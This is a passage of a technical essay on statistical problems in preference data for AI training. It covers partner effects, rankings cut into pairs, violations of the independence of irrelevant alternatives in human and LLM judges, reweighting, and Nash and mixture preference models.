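| Response without headings | 20% | 13% |
| All responses | 25% | 25% |

*Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* summarises the four effects that Hudgens and Halloran defined. For response groups, they are:

- Direct effect: the gain from having headings within one kind of group. It is 20 points at 25 per cent and 16 points at 75 per cent.
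- Indirect effect: the change for a response without headings when headings become more common around it, here 13 − 20 = −7 points.
- Total effect: the change from having no headings in a 25 per cent group to having them in a 75 per cent group, here 29 − 20 = +9 points. It equals the direct effect at 75 per cent plus the indirect effect.
- Overall effect: the change in the average over all responses, which is zero.

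In a vaccine trial, the overall effect can be the most important of the four effects, because wider vaccination can reduce the total number of infections. In a forced choice, the overall effect is always zero, as it was for pairs. Similarly, the average rank in a group of four is always 2.5. A developer who wants to know whether headings improve responses as a whole needs to measure a different outcome, such as a rating against a fixed standard.

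### Counting the exposures

Partial interference still leaves many potential outcomes. If a response could appear with any three of 100 others, it has 161,700 possible sets of companions. Classifying companions only by whether they have headings leaves eight possible patterns for three labelled companions. Under stratified interference, only the number of companions with headings matters, so the eight patterns reduce to four exposures (zero, one, two or three). Including whether the response itself has headings gives eight combinations instead of 16.

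As a mapping describes responses in more detail, the number of possible exposures grows faster in larger groups than in pairs. The earlier mapping by length, headings and correctness gave a response 12 possible exposures in a pair. In a group of four, it gives 364, even if the order of the other three responses doesn't matter.

Stratified interference can also be wrong in a way that can't occur with pairs. Two companions with headings might be near-copies or completely different, and an annotator might react differently to each case. A count of headings would treat both cases the same.

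### How a ranking becomes pairs

The Plackett-Luce model describes a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking response A is

exp(r(A)) / Σ exp(r(j)), summed over the responses j that remain.

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, as *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) notes. The probability of a full ranking is the product of the probabilities at each step. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 49 per cent.

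The model rests on an axiom that Luce proposed in 1959, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, state it as follows. For any two options x and y, and any two sets S and T that contain both,

P(x | S) / P(y | S) = P(x | T) / P(y | T).

If A scores 1, B scores 0 and they are the only two responses, annotators choose A 73 per cent of the time. Adding a response C with a score of 3 reduces A's share to 11 per cent and B's to 4 per cent, but A is still 2.7 times as likely as B to be chosen.

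This condition is stronger than separability, which concerns only pairs. Labels could pass every cycle test on pairwise comparisons and still violate the axiom when a third response appears.

The axiom justifies cutting a ranking into pairs. As the annotator ranks from the top down, the order of A and B is set when the first of them is picked. At that step, the odds of picking A rather than B are exp(r(A)) to exp(r(B)), whatever other responses remain. So A ranks above B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), just as in a separate comparison. If the axiom fails, the other responses can affect how the annotator orders A and B, and a separate comparison may give a different result.

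### How many comparisons is a ranking worth?

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but they all come from one judgement by one annotator. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C, so the third pair adds no information. An annotator who happens to like A's style will place A above several other responses at once.

When the responses are evenly matched, A's rank among K responses is equally likely to be any number from 1 to K, so its number of wins has a variance of (K² − 1)/12. If a different annotator made each of A's K − 1 comparisons, the variance would be (K − 1)/4. The ratio is (K + 1)/3, or 3.3 when K is nine. Software that treats the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as independent will therefore report standard errors about 45 per cent too small, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals will contain the true value only about 72 per cent of the time. The developer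 can fix this by clustering the standard errors by ranking, or by annotator if annotators rank several groups.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) points out that splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards the ranking's joint structure. Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings avoids this loss, which is small for evenly matched responses. The table shows how many separate comparisons, each by a different annotator, would estimate score differences equally well.

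| Responses in the group | Pairs in the ranking | Worth of a ranking cut into pairs | Worth of a ranking fitted whole | Worth of a best-of-K choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 1.8 |

In the last column, the annotator only picks a favourite. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives the likelihood of this choice, which is the first step of the Plackett-Luce model. The choice shows that the annotator prefers the winner to each of the K − 1 losers, but not how they would rank the losers. For evenly matched responses, a best-of-K choice never gives more information than two separate comparisons, however large the group, although the annotator has to read every response.

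Picking only the best response loses more information about weak responses than about strong ones. Suppose a group contains responses with scores of 4, 0 and −2. In a full ranking, the annotator always orders the two weaker responses, and puts the better of them first 88 per cent of the time. In a best-of-three choice, the annotator picks the strongest response 98 per cent of the time, and those choices give no information about which of the other two is better. A reward model trained on such choices may be poor at telling a bad answer from a terrible one.

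Treating a ranking as a series of choices also assumes that annotators work that way. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, asked five models to rank four options from best to worst, and then from worst to best. The two orders agreed completely on only 28 to 45 per cent of questions. If people also rank differently from the bottom up, pairs from the two kinds of ranking shouldn't be combined in one dataset without a check.

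### Changing the third option

Zhao and colleagues also tested the axiom directly, on 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions. They removed one of the four options and compared the new ranking of the other three with their original order, using a similarity score that is 100 for identical rankings. Average scores ranged across models from 65 to 81 when they removed a wrong option and from 50 to 66 when they removed the right answer, so the order of the wrong answers depended heavily on whether the right answer was present.

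These scores exaggerate the influence of the missing option. Just changing the labels of the four options from letters to numbers already reduced the similarity to between 87 and 93. Exam questions also have right answers, and a model may not consistently rank the same wrong answer second worst.

Tripathi and colleagues used responses from UltraFeedback, which are closer to ordinary preference data. Two Llama 3 models ranked responses A and B together with a third response, C, and then with D instead of C. The researchers counted how often replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B.

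| Judge | Third response shown last | Third response shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Near ties probably explain some of these reversals, just as they explain some of the cycles in pairwise verdicts. But random variation doesn't obviously explain why reversals are more common when the judge reads the third response first. A plausible reason is that the judge uses the first response as a standard for those that follow.

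Two tests of decision models, which return a probability for each option, measured shifts in log-odds instead of reversals. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), a pre-registered experiment, every added option changed the log-odds between the correct answer and its main rival by more than noise would explain. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the test on an open model and found that the log-odds gap between the two answers grew by 0.24 to 0.54 with each doubling of the number of options. In a fine-tuned version, the gap changed by 0.80 to 2.07. Scores from these models that were calibrated on pairs would therefore give the wrong odds in a longer list.

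### Near-copies and decoys

Choice theorists have long expected the axiom to fail when two options are nearly the same. In a standard example, a commuter is indifferent between a car and a red bus. If an otherwise identical blue bus becomes available, the axiom implies that each option gets a third of the choices. A more natural split is half for the car and a quarter for each bus. Under that split, the log-odds of the car over the red bus would rise from 0 to 0.69.

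*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 138,400 judgements by four machine judges. Eight chatbots answered 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judges picked the best of three answers, where the third came either from a close relative of the first chatbot or from an unrelated chatbot of similar strength. Using the relative raised the log-odds of the second answer over the first by 0.10 (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.16). The increase is in the predicted direction but only about a seventh the size of the full red-bus effect.

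Much of the shift may come from pooling prompts. Related chatbots tend to do well on the same prompts, so adding a related one takes wins from the first on prompts it would otherwise have won. This can happen even if the judge's choices satisfy the axiom on every prompt. When Bakshi and colleagues compared odds within prompts, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval that includes zero. The shift remained clear for two of the four judges, at 0.12 each. There is less evidence of the shift in human ratings. In a dataset where 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, the effect was clear for only one pair of related models.

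Decoys produce a more serious violation. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire one of two candidates with opposite strengths. For a nursing job, the first had three years' experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and the second had six and three. Valkanova and Yordanov then added a decoy with two and five years, worse than the first candidate in both skills. They told the models that the two skills were equally important, and they averaged the results over all orders of the candidates.

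Adding the decoy made the models more likely to choose the candidate who was better than the decoy on both attributes, in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in five of six for GPT-4. A prompt that explained the bias and warned against it did not reduce the average effect, though GPT-4's bias shrank or reversed in some occupations and grew slightly in others. The setting was artificial, with candidates described by two numbers or a number and a degree, and both models are now old.

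Differences in taste among recruiters can explain many departures from one score per response, but they can't explain why a candidate is chosen more often after a decoy is added. If each recruiter has a fixed ranking of the candidates, anyone who picks a candidate from a group of three would also pick that candidate over either of the others alone. Adding a decoy can therefore only reduce a candidate's choices or leave them unchanged, whatever the mixture of recruiters. An increase means that the decoy changed how the models compared the other two candidates. The same thing could happen when a developer samples several responses from one model and the group includes a good answer and a slightly worse draft of it.

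### Judging a long batch

Machine judges often rate many items in one prompt to save tokens. The group is then the whole batch, and a rating may depend on the ratings before it. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) gave three judges the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders and asked them to accept or reject each one. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a proposal 73.0 per cent of the time after a rejection and 66.6 per cent after an acceptance, a difference of 6.4 points (95 per cent interval 3.9 to 8.9).

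Part of this gap could arise without any memory. Each batch contains every proposal once, and an accepted proposal is probably a strong one, so the set left to follow it is slightly weaker. With 30 proposals, this can account for at most 3.4 points. Li and Ding also fitted a model that adjusts for each proposal's quality, and an acceptance still lowered the chance of another for all three judges. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the influence extended back three decisions.

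Averaging over random orders can be enough to identify the best proposal. Li and Ding prove that the proposal with the highest average acceptance rate will be the best one, given enough batches and a large enough gap between the best proposal and the rest. Balancing the orders, so that each proposal follows every other equally often, raised the rate of correct picks by 1 to 3 percentage points in one simulated setting and did not raise it in another.

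Comparing groups of items is harder. In a simulation, two groups of 15 items had the same average quality in log-odds, but quality varied much more in one group. A test based on average acceptance rates should have found a difference 5 per cent of the time, but it found one 18.1 per cent of the time with 30 batches and 54.9 per cent with 150. The test based on Li and Ding's fitted model found one 3.8 to 5.5 per cent of the time.

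The main cause of this error is the curve that turns scores into probabilities, not the order of the items. If every item in one group scores −1, the judge accepts 27 per cent of them. If half the items in another group score 1 and half score −3, the average is also −1, but the judge accepts 39 per cent. The 12-point difference is a bias if the estimand is the difference in average score, but it is the right answer if the estimand is how many items the judge will accept.

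Context can matter even when the judge rates a single answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judges rate identical answers with and without other agents' responses in view. The ratings changed in opposite directions for different judges, so no single correction would work for all of them.

### Models that include the group

If the group matters, the developer can model its influence. In the context-dependent model of Seshadri and colleagues, each companion z raises or lowers the strength of x by an amount u(x, z):

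log-strength of x in a group = Σ u(x, z), summed over the other responses z in the group.

The chance of picking x is the exponential of its log-strength divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the log-strengths in the group. The model can reproduce any set of pairwise win rates, including those with partner effects. For groups of three or more, it assumes that the other responses' influences add up. A general model would give every response a separate strength in every possible group.

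| Number of responses | One score each | Context-dependent model | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | n − 1 | n(n − 1) − 1 | (n − 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| 10 | 9 | 89 | 4,097 |
| 100 | 99 | 9,899 | about 6 × 10³¹ |

Seshadri and colleagues also offer a version with fewer parameters. It describes each response by two short lists of numbers, one for how the other responses in the group affect it and one for how it affects them. With lists of length two, 100 responses need 400 parameters.

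More labels won't identify the context-dependent model if every group has the same size. Suppose annotators choose A from a group of three 80 per cent of the time, and B and C 10 per cent each. Under the independence axiom, A must beat B 89 per cent of the time when only those two are shown. Without the axiom, any pairwise result is consistent with the data. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from all groups of two different sizes are enough to identify the model, unless one size is two and the other is the full set. A full ranking may not substitute for choices from smaller groups. The annotator makes the second choice from one response fewer, but the first choice is still on the screen and may influence the rest of the ranking.

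*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network that takes options' features as input, so it can handle options absent from its training data. The network divides an option's value into a part from the option itself, a part from each other option, a part from each pair of other options, and so on, up to a combination size the researchers choose. Pairs matter, for example, in the compromise effect, where an option gains value because it lies between two extremes.

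They tested a version without features on people's choices of transport for shopping trips. The loss on held-out data was 1.726 with one score per option, 1.569 with the influence of single companions added, and 1.526 with DeepHalo. Single companions accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement. Stopping at pairs of companions fit the training data almost as well as including every order (a loss of 1.534 against 1.533). This suggests that the huge general model is rarely necessary for travel choices. Whether the same holds for annotators reading long texts is an open question.

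These models describe choices better, but they don't give each response a single score. To use one in reinforcement learning, a developer would have to decide which other responses to group with each new response, then average its score over those groups. The developer would therefore again have to choose a partner distribution, this time over whole groups.

### What rankings reveal about annotators

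Ranking a group can reveal differences between populations that separate pairwise labels miss. Suppose half the annotators in one population rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another population, everyone is indifferent and orders the responses at random. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations, so unlinked pairwise labels cannot distinguish them. Rankings can, because the first population always puts B in the middle, while the second does so a third of the time. Five annotators from the second population would all put B in the middle only 0.4 per cent of the time, so a few rankings are usually enough to tell the populations apart.

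Three responses can be ranked in six orders. The frequencies of those orders have five free parameters, while there are only three pairwise win rates. With four responses, there are 23 free parameters and six win rates. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that pairs lack information about types of annotator, and the extra parameters in rankings contain that information. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues with a similar argument for three-way labels in direct preference optimisation. This information matters for training because a developer might want a compromise like B for a divided population, but would have no reason to favour B if everyone were indifferent.

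A ranking can mislead in this role if the third response changes how annotators see the other two. The developer can check for this by also collecting labels on separate pairs. Suppose A wins 50 per cent of its comparisons with B, and adding C raises that share to 60 per cent. As with the hiring decoys, no mixture of tastes could explain the increase. With about 400 labels of each kind, the developer would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

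## Does a score learned against one set of partners hold against another?

A score learned against one set of partners holds against another if labels are separable, because the gap between two scores is the same whichever partners the annotators saw. Otherwise, a score summarises how a response did against the partners in the training data, and it can rank responses wrongly when those partners change. A developer who knows how the partners will change can sometimes reweight the old labels. The alternatives are to fix the partners, remove them, model the pair or model the annotators, and each has a serious drawback.

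### Reweighting old labels for new partners

Training a model changes the partners its responses are compared with. If the initial model mostly gave short answers about sleep, annotators mostly compared the detailed plan with short answers. After training, most of the model's answers may be detailed plans, and the developer wants to know how each plan compares with the others. Statisticians call this problem transport, which means carrying an estimate from one population to another.

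Let P(e) be the probability that A's partner had exposure e in the training data, and Q(e) the probability of that exposure among the later partners. Then

A's win rate under Q = Σ P(e) × [Q(e) / P(e)] × p(A, e), summed over exposures e,

where p(A, e) is A's win rate against training partners with exposure e. The ratio in brackets is the weight for each label. Doing the same for B and subtracting gives the partner-averaged effect under Q.

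In the earlier example, where C's share of the partners falls from 80 to 20 per cent and B overtakes A, labels against C get a weight of 0.25 and labels against D a weight of 4. With these weights, 1,000 labels give an estimate only about as precise as 310 unweighted labels would.

A score learned against one set of partners holds against another only if the training data include every exposure that occurs with the later partners, because reweighting can't replace missing comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that methods that learn from a fixed dataset need it to cover every policy that training might produce, while methods that generate new responses during training need coverage only of the best policy.

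The exposure must also capture the features of the new partners that affect the label. In the earlier example, A does worse against long accurate partners than against long inaccurate ones. If the accurate share of long partners rose from 50 to 90 per cent, A's win rate against long partners would fall from 50 to 34 per cent, but a developer who reweights by length alone would still predict 50 per cent.

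Even a complete description of the partners won't make a score hold outside the labelling task if people judge differently there. Fu and Li argue that a conjoint experiment draws attention to the few attributes it displays, which exaggerates their effects. In their model, effects can shrink or change sign when people have more to consider, and they found support for this in existing data and in new pre-registered experiments. They also cite a study in which voters punished corruption in a survey but did not act on the same information about their own mayor. Similarly, an annotator comparing two responses side by side may care about headings that a user reading one answer would hardly notice.

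### What separability saves

Suppose labels are separable, with A scoring 1 and B scoring 0. In training, 80 per cent of partners score −2 and the rest score 0.5. Later, 80 per cent score 0.5 and the rest score 3.

| | Training partners | Later partners |
|---|---|---|
| A's win rate | 89% | 52% |
| B's win rate | 78% | 31% |
| A's lead in win rate | 11 points | 21 points |
| A's lead in score | 1 | 1 |

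The win rates need reweighting even though the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Given enough labels, fitting that model to either set of comparisons would recover the score gap without reweighting.

Without separability, the score needs reweighting too. In the example with partners C and D, A's log-odds advantage over B averages 0.62 when C makes up 80 per cent of the partners and −0.46 when C makes up 20 per cent. A cycle test on the initial model's responses can't show whether this will happen, because the optimised model may write kinds of responses that nobody has tested.

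### Realistic candidates in conjoint experiments

Political scientists have measured how much their estimates change when they average over realistic profiles. In the candidate experiment that de la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed, the uniform distribution made two-thirds of the Republican candidates neutral or pro-choice on abortion, whereas three of the 296 Republicans in Congress were. The table shows how much being a woman changes a candidate's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

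| Office | Uniform profiles | Profiles like Republicans in Congress | Profiles like Democrats in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | −0.09 | −1.98 | +5.69 |
| President | −2.42 | Similar | Similar |
| Both together | −1.25 | −2.20 | +2.64 |

De la Cuesta and colleagues show that the change in an estimate depends on how much the effect varies between profiles and how much more or less common each profile becomes. In the presidential contests, the realistic profiles differed from the uniform ones just as much, but gender hardly interacted with the other attributes, so the estimate barely changed. Likewise, new partners change a score gap only if there are partner effects.

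The realistic figures come from simulated experiments in which De la Cuesta and colleagues treated a regression fitted to the original answers as the truth. For both offices together, the simulated estimate for Democratic profiles has a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 3.7 points. Estimating directly from the original answers gave a similar figure, 2.8 points, but a wider interval of −0.2 to 5.9. The regression allows the effect of a candidate's gender to depend on the opponent's gender but on none of the opponent's other attributes, so most of the movement must come from the candidates' own attributes.

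The study's advice on design still applies to preference data. When researchers care about one attribute, de la Cuesta and colleagues recommend randomising it evenly and drawing everything else, including the opponent, from the target population. A developer studying headings could add them to a random half of the responses and draw the partners from the models the responses will compete with. If nobody knows which models those will be, the developer can repeat the analysis for several plausible mixes of models.

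### Keeping one score and naming its partners

The least disruptive remedy is to keep the Bradley-Terry score and report which partners it was learned against. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every chatbot with every other, instead of with a single baseline, and then fitting a Bradley-Terry model. With 20 chatbots, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent (Spearman) and from 82.1 to 86.3 per cent (Kendall). They also propose comparing a new chatbot only with those near its estimated strength, which would take about 5 pairings instead of 19 or 20.

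The score then accurately summarises performance against a known pool, but the pool goes out of date as models improve, because more of the comparisons that matter are with responses unlike any in it. A developer could refresh the pool by drawing partners from the current model in every round, but this can fail when preferences cycle. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. When the model mostly writes A, training favours C. Once C is common, training favours B, and then A again. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that one family of iterative methods can oscillate like this without settling. Larger updates and a greater share of partners from the current model make oscillation more likely.

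### Rating responses alone

If annotators rate one response at a time, their labels don't come from comparisons with a particular set of partners. Developers can train on such labels directly with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, one of the methods surveyed in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, which needs only "good" or "bad" for each response. The best evidence for rating responses separately comes from Tripathi and colleagues, who found that assertive or flattering rewrites swayed machine judges much less when the judges scored answers separately rather than in pairs.

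Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that separate ratings can miss subtle differences and that raters use the scale differently. Suppose raters' personal standards typically differ from the average by one point on a seven-point scale, and response A is truly 0.3 points better than response B. If different people rate the two responses, the developer needs about 175 ratings of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, even with no other noise. If each person rated both responses on separate occasions, their personal standards would cancel out.

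It would not help with a more basic limitation, which is that ratings become less able to separate responses as training succeeds. Once most responses earn a six or a seven, a developer can't tell from the ratings which is better, just when that matters most. Ratings also measure something different from choices, so they can't replace comparisons if the goal is to know which response people would pick.

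### Modelling the pair

A pair model predicts the winner from both responses, as one of the two models in Meta's chat pipeline did. It can represent partner effects, but it has to be run on every pair, so ranking 100 responses takes 4,950 runs, compared with 100 for a reward model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that such models often change their prediction when the two responses swap places, even if the training data presented them in random order.

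Their general preference model avoids both problems by giving each response a short list of numbers. In the simplest version, A has the numbers a₁ and a₂, B has b₁ and b₂, and the log-odds that A beats B are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping the responses flips the sign. If every response's second number is 1, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Spacing A, B and C equally around a circle of radius 1 produces a cycle in which each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70 per cent of the time. With enough numbers per response, the model can reproduce any table of log-odds.

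Zhang and colleagues compared it with a Bradley-Terry reward model on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and on cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback.

| Test | Base model | One score | General preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 74.9% | 82.3% |
| RewardBench | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Constructed cycles | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 50.0–62.9% | 100% |

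The last row shows that the model can represent a cycle, not that cycles are common. A reward model that gives each response one score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so it could not have scored above 67 per cent. The RewardBench gains are not evidence of partner effects either, because each test item pairs one chosen response with one rejected response, and one score per response can order any single pair correctly. The extra numbers probably made learning easier, and they helped the larger model much less.

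Training language models on these preferences gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference model in 12 settings, varying their size, the training algorithm and the number of rounds. Language models trained with the general preference model had a higher AlpacaEval win rate in all 12 settings, but a lower length-adjusted win rate in 10. After three rounds, their responses were 17 to 65 per cent longer, so much of the apparent improvement may come from a preference for length.

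Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a structural weakness. In the two-number version, a response beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it on the circle, while the members of a cycle are spread all the way round. No response can therefore beat all of them, even if annotators agree that one is better than the rest. Longer lists help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length, some cycle leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score:

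log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part(A, B).

For each response, the cyclic part averages to zero over evenly distributed partners, so r(A) is, up to a constant, A's average log-odds against those partners. The supposedly partner-free score therefore depends on the partner distribution, and a different distribution would split the same log-odds differently between the scores and the cyclic part. In Xing's example, where A leads B by e but ranks below it, the scores contribute −2e/3 to A's lead and the cyclic part contributes 5e/3.

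Huang and colleagues report that the hybrid beat both a Bradley-Terry model and the general preference model on RewardBench 2, by 1.23 per cent with the small Gemma model. A language model trained with the hybrid reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 44.75 per cent, well above those of earlier methods, but those methods differed in training algorithm as well as preference model.

### When no response beats all the others

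A pair model doesn't specify what the language model should aim for. A natural target is the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others, but it may not exist when preferences form a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares possible targets in a voting paradox like the one described earlier. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank the responses A, B, C, 35 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 65 per cent of the time, B beats C 75 per cent, and C beats A 60 per cent.

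B has the highest average win rate against the other two, 55 per cent, so a reward model trained on equally common pairs would favour it. But a rival that always answers A would beat it 65 per cent of the time. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible:

choose π to maximise the minimum of V(π, π′) over all rival policies π′,

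where V is the average win probability, as before. The solution here is a mixture.

| Policy | Hardest rival | Win rate against that rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 40% |
| Always B | A | 35% |
| Always C | B | 25% |
| A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | Any | 50% |

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) identifies this mixture with the maximal lottery, a voting rule that assigns each response a probability and draws the winner at random. If one response beats every other outright, the lottery always picks it. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from a reference model, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the game then has exactly one solution.

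Nash learning addresses the transport problem by preparing for every partner distribution at once, but it may do worse against the actual distribution than a policy chosen for it. If the rivals always answer B, the mixture wins half the time, while always answering A would win 65 per cent. The guarantee also assumes that the pair model correctly predicts unlabelled comparisons, so coverage remains a problem. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that developers have to seek out informative comparisons, because each one costs money and the rival policy keeps adapting.

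The answer also depends on the payoff scale. If payoffs are measured in log-odds instead of win probability, the mixture becomes 52, 19 and 29 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) shows that the choice of scale can matter even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. For example, a safe plan might always score 0, while a risky one scores 1 with probability 70 per cent and −4 otherwise. The risky plan wins 52 per cent of comparisons, but its average score is −0.5. With log-odds payoffs, the game favours the safe plan, as ordinary reward maximisation would.

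*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) argues that Nash learning makes poor use of repeated sampling, where a model offers several responses and each user picks one. If 60 per cent of users prefer A to every alternative, the Nash policy without a penalty always writes A. Ten samples are then ten copies of A, so the other 40 per cent of users gain nothing from the extra samples. A policy that sometimes wrote their favourite would serve them better.

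### Fitting a mixture of scores

If partner effects come only from pooling people with different tastes, a developer can give each group its own Bradley-Terry scores. Chawla and colleagues use the formula

P(A beats B) = Σ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))], summed over groups k.

Group k has share πₖ, chooses at random a fraction αₖ of the time, and otherwise follows its scores rₖ. Each group's scores hold against any partner, which in effect restores the benefit of separability within each group. As long as the groups' shares stay the same, the developer can predict comparisons that nobody has made and average the predictions over any later partner distribution.

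However, the groups are hard to recover from unlinked pairwise labels. Fang and colleagues call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". In tests on artificial data, Chawla and colleagues reliably recovered up to four groups but did worse with five. Several of their fits to real language models needed between four and five groups, and 4 of the 29 fits converged poorly.

Even with a correct mixture, the developer has to decide what to optimise. In the three-group example, each group has a different favourite, so the developer could serve the largest group, average the groups' scores or give different users different answers.
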